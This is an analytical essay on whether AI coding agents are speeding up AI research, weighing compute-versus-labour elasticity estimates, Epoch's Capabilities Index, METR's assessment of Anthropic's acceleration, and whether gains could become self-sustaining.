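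Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company's ratio of computing power to research staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. It is high if the company can easily replace researchers with processors, and near zero if it needs both in fixed proportions.

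They got two incompatible answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace processors quite well. When they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers is useless without running more large experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew even faster, so an experiment near their size became more expensive.

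Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%, though the definitions may differ. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be badly wrong. The −0.10 estimate would be affected most, because assuming a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year.

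Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite evidence that favours the pessimistic answer. One group estimated that methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If many valuable improvements appear only in large runs, agents with little compute will miss them. The elasticity probably varies with the kind of research, since testing a better way to filter data takes far less compute than testing a new architecture for the largest models.

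### A rough test with a public index

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had estimated the earlier trend at about 15 points a year, using data from April 2024 to December 2025. A later estimate, for the whole period since September 2024, was 14. Meanwhile, the share of OpenAI's staff using Codex rose from roughly 40% to nearly 98%. If uptake determined the pace of research, the index should have started to rise faster, but it hardly did.

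How much faster should it have risen? The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough answer. The efficiency of training methods has grown about threefold a year, meaning that a given capability takes a third as much computing power a year later. Training compute, the computing power that goes into a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying either quantity by a factor $x$ adds about $6.5 \ln x$ points to the index, so the two together should add

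$$6.5\,\ln 3 + 6.5\,\ln 4.5 \approx 7 + 10 = 17 \text{ points a year}$$

This is close to the actual rise. Better research methods account for only about seven of the 17 points, and agents would mainly affect those seven. If agents made research 20% faster, the index would rise by about 1.4 more points a year, which is no bigger than the differences between Epoch AI's estimates. Doubling research speed for a whole year would add seven points, which we would probably notice. If the doubling began only three months before the end of the period, it would add fewer than two.

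The test therefore counts against a large gain across the field that lasted the whole year, but it can't exclude a modest or recent one. It has other weaknesses too:

- **Lags:** researchers who took up agents in the spring may be working on models that come out in the autumn or later. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post whose title abbreviates recursive self-improvement, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.
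- **Growing compute:** the 10 points from training compute could hide a change in the seven from research, if compute grew more slowly than usual that year.
- **What the index measures:** Todd's best guess is that mathematics drives much of the recent progress on Epoch's index, whereas Anthropic's own version contains more coding and agent tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was about on trend on the public index, by outside estimates. On Anthropic's version, it made about six months of progress in two.
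- **The trend without agents:** if ideas are getting harder to find, the index might have slowed down without agents, and a steady rise would then be evidence that they helped.

The index also sped up in early 2024, about a year before Anthropic introduced Claude Code, so wide use of coding agents did not cause that change.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had much better data than the public index offers. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

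They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is why the estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

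The figure depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

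METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. This argument is weaker than a direct measurement of AI's contribution because it relies partly on ruling out other causes.

The estimate of 1.9 is also hard to reconcile with strong limits from computing power. On the rough split above, training compute adds 10 points a year and research adds seven. If the total rises to 1.9 times that, about 32 points, and training compute adds no more than before, research must add 22 points, about three times as many. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output. Anthropic may have had many more processors for experiments, labour may replace processors better than that elasticity implies, or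 the index may exaggerate the acceleration. The split comes from the whole field and may not fit Anthropic, but some exaggeration seems likely, because METR itself says that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

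Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5, so Anthropic had still not publicly claimed a doubling due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's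 early warning threshold.

The company has reasons to estimate too high and reasons to estimate too low. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes fast progress attractive, but a high estimate could take it past its own warning threshold.

### Could the gains feed themselves?

Sceptics often answer a different question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI speeds up AI progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. Research can go twice as fast without meeting that condition. Their test of it works as follows:

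1. Both the efficiency of training methods and total research effort (people and processors) have grown about threefold a year. So 1% more effort seems to produce about 1% more efficiency over time.
2. An extra 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%. That works out at about 15% per point.

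The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that the effect of each point is probably growing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

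In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This differs from the other estimate mostly because of different assumptions about how much AI helps. Replacing the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' formula with the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in METR's survey of technical workers makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

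Newer self-reports suggest the opposite. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored fewer than 4.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

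Naam's better evidence against fast automation comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks of under 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the whole period. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users more than quintupled between January and June, so wider use did not bring more reliable help with research.

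This evidence may understate how useful the agents are. An agent that needs one correction during a three-hour job may still save most of that time, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them. Even so, a tool that often fails at 15-minute tasks without help seems unlikely to replace researchers altogether soon.

Supporters of the faster view have evidence beyond METR's estimate. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI values the help, though the share may have started out tiny. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher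 by March 2028. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. People who sell AI have an interest in making such claims, but a call for a slowdown is harder to explain as advertising.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises two more arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more, and they conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in effect that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly, because a persistent agent can find many improvements that people never had time to try. He may be right about optimizing code, but Anthropic's co-founder says METR's report found that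 AI could not make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR's report also led several forecasters to expect automated research sooner, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Those updates are not independent support, since they respond to the same partly hidden evidence. The pace of progress alone can't settle the argument either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI development mathematically, shows that the self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast even when the loop is not self-amplifying.

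### Factories, searched networks and better measures

The economic historian Paul David described an earlier case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Many American factories first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, when factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work. That was about four decades after the first central power station opened, and only around half of factory machinery ran on electric motors by then. Both the slow spread of motors and the slow redesign of factories delayed the gains.

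Coding agents spread far faster than electricity did, so any delay before they speed up research is more likely to come from the need to redesign work than from slow adoption. Johnston and colleagues similarly argue that the value of agents depends on whether organisations can rebuild their work and review processes around delegation. A laboratory can change how it reviews code much more quickly than a factory owner can put up a new building, so the delay should be shorter than it was for electricity. But it could easily last longer than the ten months over which Codex became nearly universal at OpenAI.

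AutoML influenced machine learning research without being widely used. Few researchers ran architecture searches, but many could reuse the results, such as EfficientNet. Agents can have the same effect. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut the training time of language models by 1%. A few people can run such a system, and everyone who trains models with its improvements benefits.

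Wide uptake is neither necessary nor sufficient for faster research. Uptake does limit the gains when they have to come from individual researchers doing their own work faster. If a tenth of a laboratory's researchers use a tool that doubles their output, the laboratory's average output rises by only 10%. Once nearly everyone uses the tool, uptake can hardly rise further, so it no longer helps predict whether research will speed up again.

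Cunningham and colleagues list more informative measures that companies could share. The most important is how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. Measuring this requires companies to publish the training compute of recent models. They also want to know how each company divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produced. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, instead of individual users, how much more value AI lets employees produce.

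To estimate the elasticity of substitution, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. Doubling may be too small a change, though. In the production function above, twice the researchers yields 1.3 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.5 times at 2.58, and few managers could tell the two apart. With ten times the researchers, the figures would be 1.8 and 4.6.
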